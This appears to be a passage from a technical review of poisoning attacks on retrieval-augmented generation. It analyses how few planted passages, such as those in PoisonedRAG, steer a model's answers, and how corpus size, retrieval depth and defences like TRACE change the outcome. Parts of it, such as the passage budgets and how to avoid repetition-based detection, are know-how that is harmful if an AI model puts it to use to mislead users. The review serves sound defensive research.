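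The headline result shows that five planted passages can outscore nearly everything in a corpus of millions for the question they target. The attack also succeeded in a corpus of 21 million passages. The result also shows that models of the time usually repeated a claim when all the passages they were given supported it. It provides little evidence about how a model responds to a mix of true and false passages, because the model was rarely given any true ones.

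Korn (2026) similarly argues in *Architecture Matters* that when the attacker's documents dominate the context, the experiment tests whether a model follows adversarial instructions, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. The criticism is sound, although "instructions" is slightly inaccurate because the passages in *PoisonedRAG* make false claims and don't give orders. The operator told the model to answer from the retrieved passages, so a model that reads five passages naming Gandalf and answers "Gandalf" has done what the operator asked.

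The setting is still realistic for some systems. If a system gives its model five passages and doesn't check where they come from, an attacker can easily plant five and make the context as one-sided as it was in the experiment. For that system, 97% is a fair estimate of the risk to a question whose wording the attacker knows. The estimate doesn't apply to a system whose model also reads true passages.

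*Prevented is Not Protected* repeated the attack with a newer model, Llama-3-8B, then retested the successful cases with only one planted passage kept at a time. At least one of the five was enough by itself in all 96 successful cases on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on Natural Questions, so the passages evidently don't need to support one another. But when the attacker planted only one passage and it had to share the context with clean ones, the success rates were 60% and 64%. The other four seem to help mostly by taking up places that clean passages would otherwise fill.

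### When the attack fails

A model can also draw on what it learned in training, and many of the target questions have well-known answers. Zou and colleagues trace their failed attacks to two causes, one of which is that a clean passage sometimes reached the model. When asked who wrote "What Child Is This?", GPT-4 gave the name in a clean passage, William Chatterton Dix, although it had also received a planted passage that credited John Newton.

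In other cases the planted passage contained the right answer. When GPT-4 wrote a false text about the name of a chemical ion, it mentioned the ion's usual name and claimed that the name had changed. GPT-3.5 then answered with the usual name. An attacker could remove such mistakes by checking the texts more carefully, so five passages could succeed more often than the black-box rates show.

A wholly false context doesn't always lead to the false answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested this by altering passages after retrieval, using editing rules such as replacing numbers. The model adopted the false claim in 10.8% of cases with one altered passage and 23.5% with two. With three, which left nothing in the context intact, the rate fell to 15.2%. The paper attributes the drop to the model becoming more inclined to refuse.

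Two differences may account for the gap between 15% and 97%. The passages in *PoisonedRAG* all support the same answer, while passages altered by rule may support different ones. *PoisonedRAG* also tested each text on a model before planting it. Removing all true information from the context is apparently not enough unless the context also supplies a consistent and plausible false answer.

### Self-RAG, CRAG and an agent

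Zou and colleagues also attacked three more elaborate systems. Self-RAG uses a language model trained to decide when to retrieve text and to criticise its own output. CRAG, or corrective RAG, adds a small evaluator that grades the retrieved passages, for example on their relevance to the question. The third system was an agent built on ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The agent could search the corpus repeatedly, up to a limit on steps. The table compares the black-box success rates with those of the basic system.

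| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG with PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| ReAct agent | 72% | 58% | 52% |

Across both kinds of attack, the success rates against Self-RAG and CRAG are between 70% and 87%. The attacker's retrieval F1 scores were the same as before, so the loss of 12 to 23 points in the black-box setting happened after retrieval. Some of that loss may be due to the change of model, because Self-RAG comes with its own. Success rates are still high because both systems try to make the model rely on relevant text, and a planted passage is about exactly the right subject.

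The agent resisted the attack better, especially on HotpotQA, where the attack's success rate fell by 41 points. Zou and colleagues don't say why, but a plausible reason is that the agent writes its own search queries. In their example, an agent that needs the number of episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire* searches only for the name of the season. A passage built around the full question may rank lower for this shorter query. Each further search also gives clean passages another chance to enter the context.

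*POISONCRAFT* (2025) supports this reading, observing that the attack relies on copying the target question and loses much of its effect when the attacker doesn't have it. The agent still gave the false answer more than half the time, though, so searching repeatedly was a weak protection.

Present-day agents are far more capable than that one, but false evidence can still mislead them. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten models as agents that research a question on the web, with false evidence at three levels of sophistication. In cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash encountered the false evidence, it ended up endorsing the false claim 35.9% of the time at the lowest level and 43.8% at the highest. These rates are lower than the ReAct ones, but the experiment didn't plant five passages per question in a fixed corpus, so the difference doesn't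 measure how much agents have improved.

### Effects on other questions

The planted passages had almost no effect on questions the attacker hadn't chosen. The retriever rarely returned them for the 1,000 non-target questions Zou and colleagues tried, and when it did, the answer usually stayed the same. The black-box passages changed none of the answers, and the white-box passages changed 0.4%. In the paper's example of a stray retrieval, the retriever returned a planted passage about the number of Death Stars for a question about the number of seasons of a *Star Wars* series.

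An operator who checks a random sample of questions will therefore almost certainly miss the attack, because four changed answers in 1,000 would be hard to tell apart from the ordinary mistakes of a system that gets 30% of the Natural Questions targets wrong even without one.

However, the 1,000 questions were selected at random. Questions on the same subject as a target are more likely to retrieve its planted passages, and a random sample would contain very few such questions. An operator who suspects that a particular subject has been targeted would do better to test questions about it.

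### Five passages against later models

The eight answering models date from around 2023, and hardly anyone would choose them for a new system today. The attack's success rates describe only how those models behaved. There are fewer replications on later models than you would expect for such a well-known result, and many of them change something besides the model.

The closest comparison is *Prevented is Not Protected*, from October 2026. It used the same retriever, N = k = 5, substring matching and 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Llama-3-8B gave the target answer to 92% of the Natural Questions set and 96% of the HotpotQA set. Mistral-7B reached 98% and 100%, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 95% on HotpotQA. These models came out in 2024, a year or so after the original eight, and the attack succeeded no less often against them.

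The replication also measured how often the target answer appears without an attack, which the original didn't report. On HotpotQA it appeared in 17% of Llama-3-8B's unattacked replies, 8% of Llama-3.1-70B's and 19% of Mistral-7B's, probably because many HotpotQA questions ask for a choice between two named things and a reply can easily mention both. In 79 of the 96 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the target answer appeared only under attack. On Natural Questions, this was true of 90 of the 92 successes. If PaLM 2 behaved similarly, its 99% on HotpotQA overstates the effect of the attack, while its 97% on Natural Questions is about right.

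These high rates don't depend entirely on substring matching. The replication also tested a system whose prompt warned the model about unreliable evidence, and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the target. With five planted passages, the judged rates were 93% on HotpotQA and 91% on Natural Questions. These rates cover only the 76 and 65 questions, respectively, for which the judge reached a clear verdict on both this system and the defence in the comparison, so the rates for the full set could be lower. The warning did little good when the context contained nothing reliable to prefer.

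*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found the attack weaker in 2025. Its judge counted success on 81% of the targets in both HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and on 62% in Natural Questions. The retrieval F1 on HotpotQA was 1.00, which is possible only if N equals k, so the model again read almost nothing but planted text. On Natural Questions the F1 was 0.96, the same as in the original, yet the success rate was 35 points lower, so retrieval can't explain the difference. The scoring rule probably explains part of it, but human readers confirmed the original 97% for PaLM 2, so the model, its instructions or the choice of questions must matter too. Korn notes that Claude models resisted the attack markedly better than others in this benchmark.

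Instructions can matter a great deal. *DisarmRAG* (2025) tested the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack against four newer models under five different defensive prompts, which encourage the model to correct false information that it has read. The success rates were far below the original ones:

| Model | Lowest rate over five prompts | Highest rate over five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 12% | 21% |
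| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 39% |

GPT-OSS, the most resistant of the four, is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Reasoning may explain some of its resistance. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the *PoisonedRAG* attack was less effective on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than on a standard Qwen model of the same size. The paper also presents an attack designed for reasoning models, which succeeded more often on the reasoning model than on the standard one. Reasoning seems to help against the kind of passage *PoisonedRAG* plants, but an attacker can adapt to it.

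*InceptionRAG* splits its false claim across two linked passages. The attack succeeded on 82% to 88% of targets with the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, about as often as with the much older GPT-3.5. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones, which the paper attributes to their skill in connecting the two passages.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested another attack on more recent models, with success rates of 47% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for Llama 4. There were only 15 scenarios, so these rates correspond to 7, 9 and 14 successes, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.3 runs from about 25% to 70%. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 is probably real, but the one between GPT-5.3 and Claude could easily be chance. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) also found large differences between models when it compared single-passage attacks on eight of them. The number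 of planted passages needed to change one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another, even among models of the same year.

Researchers still use the original passages. *GuardRAG*, a defence from October 2026, takes the set that Zou and colleagues released and keeps their default of k = 5. A fixed set makes defences easier to compare, but the planted text stays as GPT-4 wrote it while the answering models improve. An attacker today could have a current model write the passages and test them on a current model before planting them. A low success rate for the released set would show that those passages are outdated, and five newer ones might still be enough to change an answer.

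## Whether a larger corpus raises the number of passages needed

A larger corpus does not necessarily require an attacker to plant more passages. The model receives only k passages, so extra clean text makes an attack harder only if some of that text scores well on the target question.

### The argument from how retrieval works

The argument that size doesn't matter has three premises:

1. A passage's score depends only on the question and that passage, so it doesn't change when the corpus grows.
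2. A planted passage has to beat only the k-th best clean passage. The millions that rank lower have no effect.
3. Unrelated passages don't compete. A passage about tax law scores too low on a question about *The Lord of the Rings* to take one of the k places.

If all three hold, adding ten million passages about tax law would not change the context the retriever returns, so an attacker who needed five planted passages would still need five.

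With several planted passages, the bar in premise 2 differs for each. The j-th best planted passage enters the context if it outscores the clean passage ranked k − j + 1. At k = 5, the best planted passage has to outscore the fifth-best clean one, and the fifth-best planted passage has to outscore the best clean one. Only the top five clean passages affect this, however many others the corpus contains.

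*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar-sounding result for training data. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Poisoned training documents change the model's parameters, whereas planted passages leave the model unchanged and have to be retrieved each time someone asks the question.

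### How slowly the bar rises

Premise 3 is too strong as stated, because a few of several million unrelated passages may score well by chance. A simple model of this effect treats the clean passages' scores for a question as independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of D scores then lies about √(2 ln D) standard deviations above the mean. The table gives this figure and the median fifth-highest score for four corpus sizes, both in standard deviations above the mean. A single planted passage must beat the fifth-highest score to be retrieved at k = 5.

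| Clean passages (D) | Highest score, √(2 ln D) | Fifth-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.80 | 3.91 |
| 2,681,468 | 5.44 | 4.64 |
| 21,015,324 | 5.81 | 5.05 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.44 | 5.74 |

The formula for the highest score is an approximation that gives values 0.3 to 0.4 too high at these sizes, but the differences between rows are about right. A corpus nearly eight times as large as Natural Questions raises the highest score by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Raising it by one standard deviation would require a corpus about 380 times as large as Natural Questions, or a billion passages.

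The score needed to reach the top five rises slowly as the corpus grows, so the effect of size depends on the planted passage's margin over its rivals. In this model, the number of clean passages above any fixed score grows in proportion to the corpus. If a planted passage barely makes the top five among 2.68 million passages, about 37 clean passages will outscore it among 21 million. A planted passage that scores half a standard deviation above the smaller corpus's cutoff will still be in the top five in the larger corpus.

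Where the margin is too small, planting more passages of the same kind may not help much. If they all score about the same, they all fall short of the score needed for retrieval. Extra passages help if their scores vary, since each is another chance to reach that score, but an attacker would probably gain more by writing one passage that matches the question better. So even when a larger corpus defeats an attack, the attacker doesn't necessarily need more passages.

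### What the model leaves out

Real scores depend on a passage's subject, so they aren't independent draws from one distribution. For the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, the highest-scoring clean passages are about Tolkien's books and the films, not unrelated passages that scored high by chance. When a question already has several close matches, adding unrelated passages may raise the score a planted passage has to beat even less than the model predicts, while adding a few on the same subject could raise it much more.

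Retrievers also make mistakes that the model doesn't capture. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, studied how often irrelevant text outscores the passage that a searcher wants. If each irrelevant passage has a chance p of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does in a corpus of n passages is

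1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With p at one in 100 million, this probability is about 2.6% for 2.68 million passages and 19% for 21 million. Reimers and Gurevych also show that p is higher when the vectors have fewer dimensions. Their formula for p assumes that vectors spread evenly over the available space. In practice, encoders crowd them into a narrow part of it, so irrelevant passages are closer to the question than the formula predicts.

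To measure the effect, they built indexes that contained the relevant passages and up to 100 million strings of random letters, then counted the questions for which at least one random string outscored the relevant passage. This never happened with BM25, a standard keyword-based method. The table compares BM25 with two retrievers that use 768-number vectors, one that they trained on MS MARCO and one by Karpukhin and colleagues. In the test of the second, each random string had a real Wikipedia title.

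| Random strings in the index | BM25, MS MARCO | Vector retriever, MS MARCO | Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 2.12% | 2.48% |
| 1 million | 0% | 3.32% | 5.59% |
| 10 million | 0% | 5.09% | 9.31% |
| 100 million | 0% | 7.03% | 12.08% |

So premise 3 is false for these retrievers, since even gibberish sometimes competes. But the effect grows slowly. A thousand times more gibberish roughly triples the rate for one retriever and multiplies it by five for the other. If p were the same for every question, these rates would have risen far more. So p probably varies, with a small group of questions lying close to the region where random text ends up and the rest well away from it.

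These rates are for genuine passages, which nobody wrote to match the question. A planted passage that contains the question's wording usually scores higher, so gibberish should outrank it less often. Unrelated text can also push a genuine passage out of the context while leaving the planted one in, which would help the attacker.

Real text pushes relevant passages down the ranking more than gibberish does. Reimers and Gurevych also started with an index of only the relevant MS MARCO passages and added random passages from the same collection until it held all 8.8 million. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the relevant passage's rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and zero below tenth). The average for their best retriever fell from 0.91 with 10,000 passages to 0.29 with the full collection. Part of this fall isn't error, because MS MARCO labels few of the relevant passages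 and some of the added ones were good answers too. An attacker's passage still has to compete with those answers, though, even if they are unlabelled.

### Five passages among 21 million

Zou and colleagues also attacked a chatbot that searched the same 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages as Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. They reused their earlier target questions and default settings, with five planted passages per question. The table compares the results with those from each question set's own corpus.

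| Target questions | Size of own corpus | Attack | ASR, own corpus | ASR, 21 million | F1, own corpus | F1, 21 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | Black-box | 97% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 5.23 million | Black-box | 99% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MS MARCO | 8.84 million | Black-box | 91% | 94% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | White-box | 97% | 97% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
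| HotpotQA | 5.23 million | White-box | 94% | 94% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MS MARCO | 8.84 million | White-box | 90% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

No success rate changed by more than three points, and with 100 questions per set, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The Natural Questions rows are the most informative about size because both corpora come from Wikipedia. The larger one has almost eight times as many passages, but the black-box F1 fell by only 0.01, which corresponds to about five more clean passages among the 500 retrieved for the 100 questions.

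For the MS MARCO questions, the planted passages did better in Wikipedia than in MS MARCO's own corpus, even though Wikipedia is more than twice the size. The number of clean passages among the 500 fell from about 55 with MS MARCO's corpus to about 25 with Wikipedia. This is probably because MS MARCO's questions are Bing queries and its corpus is web text collected with Bing, so Wikipedia may well have fewer passages that closely match the questions. The number of close matches seems to matter more here than the total number of passages.

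The test used only one passage count, so it can't show whether the number of planted passages needed rises with corpus size. It could have missed even an increase from two to four. Passages that repeat the target question also outscore competing passages by a wide margin, and the simple model predicts that corpus size affects such passages least.

### Experiments that vary the size

Qian comes closer to isolating the effect of corpus size. He tested his white-box attack, with one planted passage per question, on Natural Questions corpora ranging from 100,000 to 21 million passages. He planted 3,452 passages in each corpus, so their share fell as the corpus grew. The table gives the share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top ten, and the attack's success rate according to his judge.

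| Corpus size | Planted share of corpus | In the top ten | Judged ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Here a larger corpus clearly does make the attack harder, but only gradually. The success rate fell by less than a third as the corpus grew 210-fold and the planted share shrank accordingly. On average, each tenfold increase in corpus size lowered the retrieval rate by about 5 points and the success rate by about 8.

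Qian's result differs from that of Zou and colleagues partly because he builds passages differently. He starts from a real passage on the subject and adjusts it for retrieval while keeping it fluent, so it doesn't open with the target question. It probably outscores clean passages in retrieval by less than theirs do. He also plants only one passage, so no other planted passage can replace it if it drops out of the context.

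The success rate fell by 18.3 points, more than the retrieval rate, which fell by 12.2. Qian suggests that even when the retriever returns the planted passage, legitimate text may dilute its influence. The gap may also arise because the model in his main set-up receives five passages, while the retrieval rate covers the top ten. If a planted passage drops from fourth place to eighth, the model no longer receives it, but it still counts as retrieved.

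Even in this experiment, other things vary along with corpus size. The sampling was designed to keep the number of relevant passages per question roughly constant, but the added text comes from Wikipedia and may contain more passages that answer the questions. The 100,000-passage corpus is a separate, reduced sample, while the larger ones all contain the 361,000-passage corpus plus additions. For corpora of 5 million passages or more, Qian scored a sample of 1,500 questions, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2 to 2.5 points.

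His results on MS MARCO again show that corpora can differ in much more than size. The same attack had a judged success rate of 54.8% with 8.8 million passages, higher than on the Natural Questions corpus of 1 million, although size alone would suggest a lower rate.

*ToxicRAG* used a simpler design, with HotpotQA corpora of 1,000 to 100,000 clean passages. Each corpus contained the relevant passages for all 100 target questions, and the rest were chosen at random. The success rate of the paper's attack varied less with corpus size than that of an attack by Zhang and colleagues. The design suits the question well, but each size was tested only once, and the largest corpus was less than 2% of the full HotpotQA collection. In the smallest corpus, the 100 planted passages made up about 9% of the total.

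No published experiment appears to vary only corpus size up to millions of passages. None of these experiments measures the smallest number of planted passages that suffices at each size, which is needed to show whether that number rises as the corpus grows. An experimenter could measure it by poisoning a fixed corpus, adding filler that contains no answers (as Reimers and Gurevych did), and finding the smallest sufficient number again after each addition.

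### When added passages do compete

In practice, corpora usually grow by adding meaningful text. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) measured how often the retrieved passages contained the right answer as a corpus of web pages grew. The rate generally rose with size, because a larger collection is more likely to include a passage that states the answer. The experiment involved no attack, but such passages could displace planted text from the retrieved results or contradict it. The benefit is probably greatest for subjects that many people write about. For an obscure question, even ten million more pages might not add a competing passage.

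Adding even a small number of relevant texts to the corpus can make an attack much less successful. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adding five correct-answer texts for each target question enlarged the Natural Questions corpus by about 0.02% and cut the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack's success rate from 62% to 11%. These texts compete unusually well for retrieval because each begins with the target question, as the planted passages do.

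Unrelated documents can also interfere if the system searches for matching words. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) tested agents that search partly by scanning for words. It enlarged the collection from 100,000 documents to a million by adding long educational web articles. Accuracy fell for every method, from 77% to 69% for one agent and from 84% to 79% for the best one. Long articles contain many words, some of which match a search by accident. Random letters rarely form a word from the question, which explains why BM25 ignored them in the test by Reimers and Gurevych. The 2026 experiment had no planted passages either, so it isn't clear whether the extra matches would hurt an attacker more than they hurt the true answer.

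Premise 1 also fails for keyword methods. BM25 gives more weight to words that few documents contain, so adding documents can change the score of a passage already in the corpus. This probably makes little difference to a planted passage that repeats the whole question, because the passage matches every word, whatever the weights.

The whole argument also assumes that the retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages. Reimers and Gurevych used exact search, which guarantees this. Large systems often use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index and sometimes misses a high-scoring passage. The missed passage could be a planted one or a genuine competitor, so approximate search doesn't consistently help or hinder the attack. If misses were independent, planting several passages would make it much less likely that the search missed them all. But planted passages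 for the same question tend to have similar vectors, so a search that misses one may well miss the others. None of these experiments compares exact and approximate search on the same poisoned corpus.

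## How success changes with planted passages and retrieval depth

Corpus size affects the answer only by changing which k passages the model receives. An attacker can plant more passages to try to get more of them retrieved. Raising k lets an operator leave more room for genuine text.

### How much of the context an attacker can fill

Suppose that every planted passage outranks every genuine one. The retriever then fills the k places with planted passages until it runs out of passages or places, so the number in the context is the smaller of N and k. The poison share is therefore

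min(N, k) / k.

Each additional planted passage adds 1/k to the share until N reaches k, and nothing after that. The table gives the share for several values of N and k.

| Planted passages (N) | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

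To keep the same share of the retrieved context, an attacker has to increase the number of planted passages (N) in proportion to the number retrieved (k). Filling half the context takes 5 planted passages at k = 10 and 25 at k = 50. These are minimums, since genuine passages may outrank some of the planted ones.

Zou and colleagues varied N and k one at a time, keeping the other at five, and the success rate rose and fell with the share. With k = 5, success rose until N reached five and then levelled off. With N = 5, success was high up to k = 5 and fell beyond that. Whenever k was larger than N, the retriever returned nearly all of the planted passages (recall was close to 1), so the formula is a good approximation for this attack. Other answering models gave very similar curves.

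Success levels off because the context is already full of planted passages. At k = 5, a sixth planted passage can do little except replace another planted one. Recall and F1 fall once N exceeds k, but only because there is no room for the surplus passages, so the drop doesn't mean the attack is weaker. The surplus passages could still help the attacker if the operator later deleted some of the others or raised k.

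### How many of the five passages have to be false

Changing N or k affects both what the retriever returns and how the model responds. To isolate the model's response, Zou and colleagues also gave the model five passages directly and set how many were planted, from one to five. They chose the planted passages at random. The table shows the success rates.

| Question set and attack | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
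|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 40% | 67% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 51% | 75% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| MS MARCO, black-box | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| MS MARCO, white-box | 35% | 56% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The first planted passage has by far the largest effect. Averaged over the three black-box rows, success is 49% with one passage, 68% with two, 82% with three, 90% with four and almost 100% with five. The second passage adds about 20 points, and each later one adds between 8 and 14.

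The poison budget therefore depends heavily on the success rate the attacker wants. For the black-box attack, these are the smallest numbers of planted passages in the context that reached three different rates:

| Success rate wanted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The boundaries are imprecise because 100 questions are too few to distinguish a budget of four planted passages from one of five. The budgets also include only passages that reach the context, so an attacker whose passages sometimes miss the top five would have to plant more.

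These rates help explain the headline results. In the default black-box attack on Natural Questions, the context held an average of 4.8 planted passages. Linear interpolation between 90% success with four passages and 100% with five predicts 98%, and the measured rate was 97%. On MS MARCO, where the average was 4.45, the same method predicts 96%, but the measured rate was 91%. One possible reason is that some questions had far fewer than four planted passages in the context.

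With retrieval excluded, the black-box passages did better than the white-box ones in 11 of 15 cases. With a single planted passage, they led by 3 to 9 points. This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that tuning a passage to the retriever slightly damages its meaning.

The values in the left-hand columns are probably a little too high, because substring matching tends to overstate success more when the context is mixed. The experiment also has no column for zero planted passages, so it doesn't show how often the target answer would have appeared anyway.

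### Retrieving more passages as a defence

If an attacker plants only five passages, an operator who retrieves 50 will get at least 45 genuine ones. Zou and colleagues call this defence knowledge expansion. On HotpotQA, retrieving 50 passages instead of five cut the success rate from 99% to 41% for the black-box attack and from 94% to 43% for the white-box attack.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions when about 90% of the context was clean. Black-box success fell by a factor of only 2.4 while the poisoned share of the context fell by a factor of ten. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack, since HotpotQA replies sometimes contain the target answer without an attack.

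The attacker can respond by planting more passages. At k = 50, the success rate rose again as N increased. At 1.24 GPT-4 requests per HotpotQA passage, writing enough passages to fill all 50 places would take about 62 requests. The attacker makes those requests once, while the operator has to process a context ten times as long for every question, including those nobody has attacked.

### From one planted document to five

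*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask. The attack rewrites a genuine document to contain false claims. A language model then invents questions that six kinds of reader might ask, from a novice to an expert, and works them into the text. The attack revises the document for up to 20 rounds, using a stand-in retriever and answering model to choose the best version. A fact-level attack targets one fact in the document, while a document-level attack tries to cause false answers to questions about any of its main facts.

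Most of the detailed tests used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Its corpus had only about 40,100 documents, though they were roughly three times as long as the passages in Natural Questions. GPT-4o mini answered from the top five documents, and GPT-5 mini judged the replies. The experimenters ran 1,000 trials with real questions that had not been used to develop the attack. In each trial, they added one planted document, asked the question and then removed the document. This kept documents planted for other questions out of the context, avoiding the problem that inflated retrieval rates in *ToxicRAG*.

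With one planted document, the fact-level attack has a reported success rate of 78.34%. This rate appears to cover only the 757 of 1,000 trials in which the retriever returned the document. The paper leaves the rate undefined for attacks that the retriever never returned, and 78.34% matches 593 successes out of 757 but no whole number out of 1,000. On that reading, the success rate over all 1,000 trials was 59.3%.

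The experimenters then planted up to five documents for each question, with k still at five. The extra documents paraphrased the same claims. Success rose with each added document for the fact-level attack, reaching 90.20%, and also rose steadily for the document-level attack. Adding four documents cut the fact-level attack's failure rate from about 22% to 10%, a reduction of a little over half.

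If the 90.20% also excludes questions for which no planted document reached the context, the rate over all questions could be lower. Adding documents shouldn't reduce the chance that at least one reaches the context, so the overall rate should be between about 68% and 90%, compared with 59% for a single document.

The gain is smaller than in the mixtures Zou and colleagues tested, where going from one planted passage to five roughly doubled the success rate. The single document in *MIRAGE* was longer and had been repeatedly revised to make it persuasive, so there was less room for improvement. Paraphrases of one document may also tend to fail on the same questions.

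### A larger set is easier to detect

Planting more passages also leaves more evidence of the attack. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE, a detector that depends on repetition. It finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the answering model, then looks for influential phrases that recur across passages. A second test checks whether those phrases influence the model consistently.

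In a test on the original *PoisonedRAG* passages, with five planted and five retrieved (N = k = 5), TRACE flagged more than 90% of attacks for nearly all combinations of model and dataset when it required a phrase to recur in three of the five passages. Settings that required four passages brought the overall false-alarm rate on clean contexts below 10%.

One or two planted passages would not reach a threshold of three by themselves. In the black-box mixtures above, two planted passages out of five still succeeded on 64% to 76% of questions. An attacker could accept a success rate 24 to 36 points lower to make this kind of detection much harder. The operator could lower the threshold to two, but genuine passages also repeat one another. On 17 sets of retrieved passages, each with at least three clean passages supporting the right answer, TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of tests, even with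 a threshold of four.

The *CamoDocs* attack is sensitive to its budget for a similar reason, since more planted passages form a cluster that a filter finds more easily. When Zou and colleagues tried a filter that removes only exact copies, every attack success rate stayed the same because GPT-4 had written each false text separately.

A detector that checks documents one at a time doesn't benefit from repetition in the same way. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o mini acted as the detector and recognised only 2.6% of the attack's documents as adversarial. If detections were independent, it would catch at least one of five documents about 12% of the time. Detections are unlikely to be independent when the documents paraphrase the same text, so the true figure could well be lower.

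### Exposure in 432 configurations

The experiments so far suggest that a larger k makes an attack harder. Pereira and colleagues found that a larger k made a planted passage more likely to reach the model, which seems to conflict with those results.

They tested every combination of seven settings, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations.

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
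| Question set | HotpotQA, MS MARCO |
| Retriever | BM25, BGE (a vector retriever), a graph-based retriever |
| Retrieval depth (k) | 2, 3, 5 |
| Databases | One, poisoned; two, one of them poisoned; two, both poisoned |
| Chunk size | 512 or 768 tokens |
| Overlap between chunks | 64 or 100 tokens |
| Answering model | Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b |

The questions came in 100 pairs, each with a HotpotQA question and a similar one from MS MARCO. For each question, a language model wrote a planted passage that opens with the question and the false answer. The graph-based retriever follows links between related documents instead of ranking them by similarity alone.

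A linear regression then estimated how much each setting changed each outcome, averaged over the other settings. Exposure is the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the top k, and rank is that passage's position, with 1 at the top. The table gives changes in rank as numbers of places and all other changes in percentage points. Pereira and colleagues list only the five largest effects for each outcome, so a dash marks an effect smaller than those five.

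| Change | Exposure | Rank | Abstention | Correct answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 instead of 2 | +4.2 | – | −3.9 | – | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | +0.82 | −5.4 | – | – |
| BGE instead of BM25 | −4.0 | – | −2.5 | +9.8 | −7.3 |
| Graph-based instead of BM25 | −17.0 | +0.48 | +7.8 | +6.5 | −14.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | +0.34 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | – | −8.0 | −8.8 | +16.9 |
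| Two databases instead of one | – | +1.69 | – | +6.0 | −4.4 |
| Two poisoned databases instead of one | – | −1.58 | – | −6.6 | +6.2 |

They also measured the gap in retrieval score between the best planted passage and the best clean one. The coefficients were −0.402 for BGE, −0.317 for the graph-based retriever, −0.114 for MS MARCO, −0.035 for k = 5 and +0.025 for a second poisoned database. The BGE and graph-based coefficients are hard to interpret because BM25 and vector retrievers normally produce scores on different scales.

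Going from k = 2 to k = 5 raised exposure by 9.2 points, but depth is missing from the list of effects on ASR, so it changed ASR by at most 4.4 points, the smallest effect listed. The changes in abstentions, correct answers and ASR must add up to zero. Abstentions fell by 5.4 points, so correct answers and ASR together rose by 5.4. Correct answers could have risen by at most 6.0 points, the smallest effect on their own list, so the change in ASR was between −0.6 and +4.4 points.

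Greater retrieval depth therefore gave the attacker much more exposure, but increased attack success by at most about half as much. Correct answers also rose by at least one point, presumably because the model had often declined to answer when it had only two passages and neither was useful.

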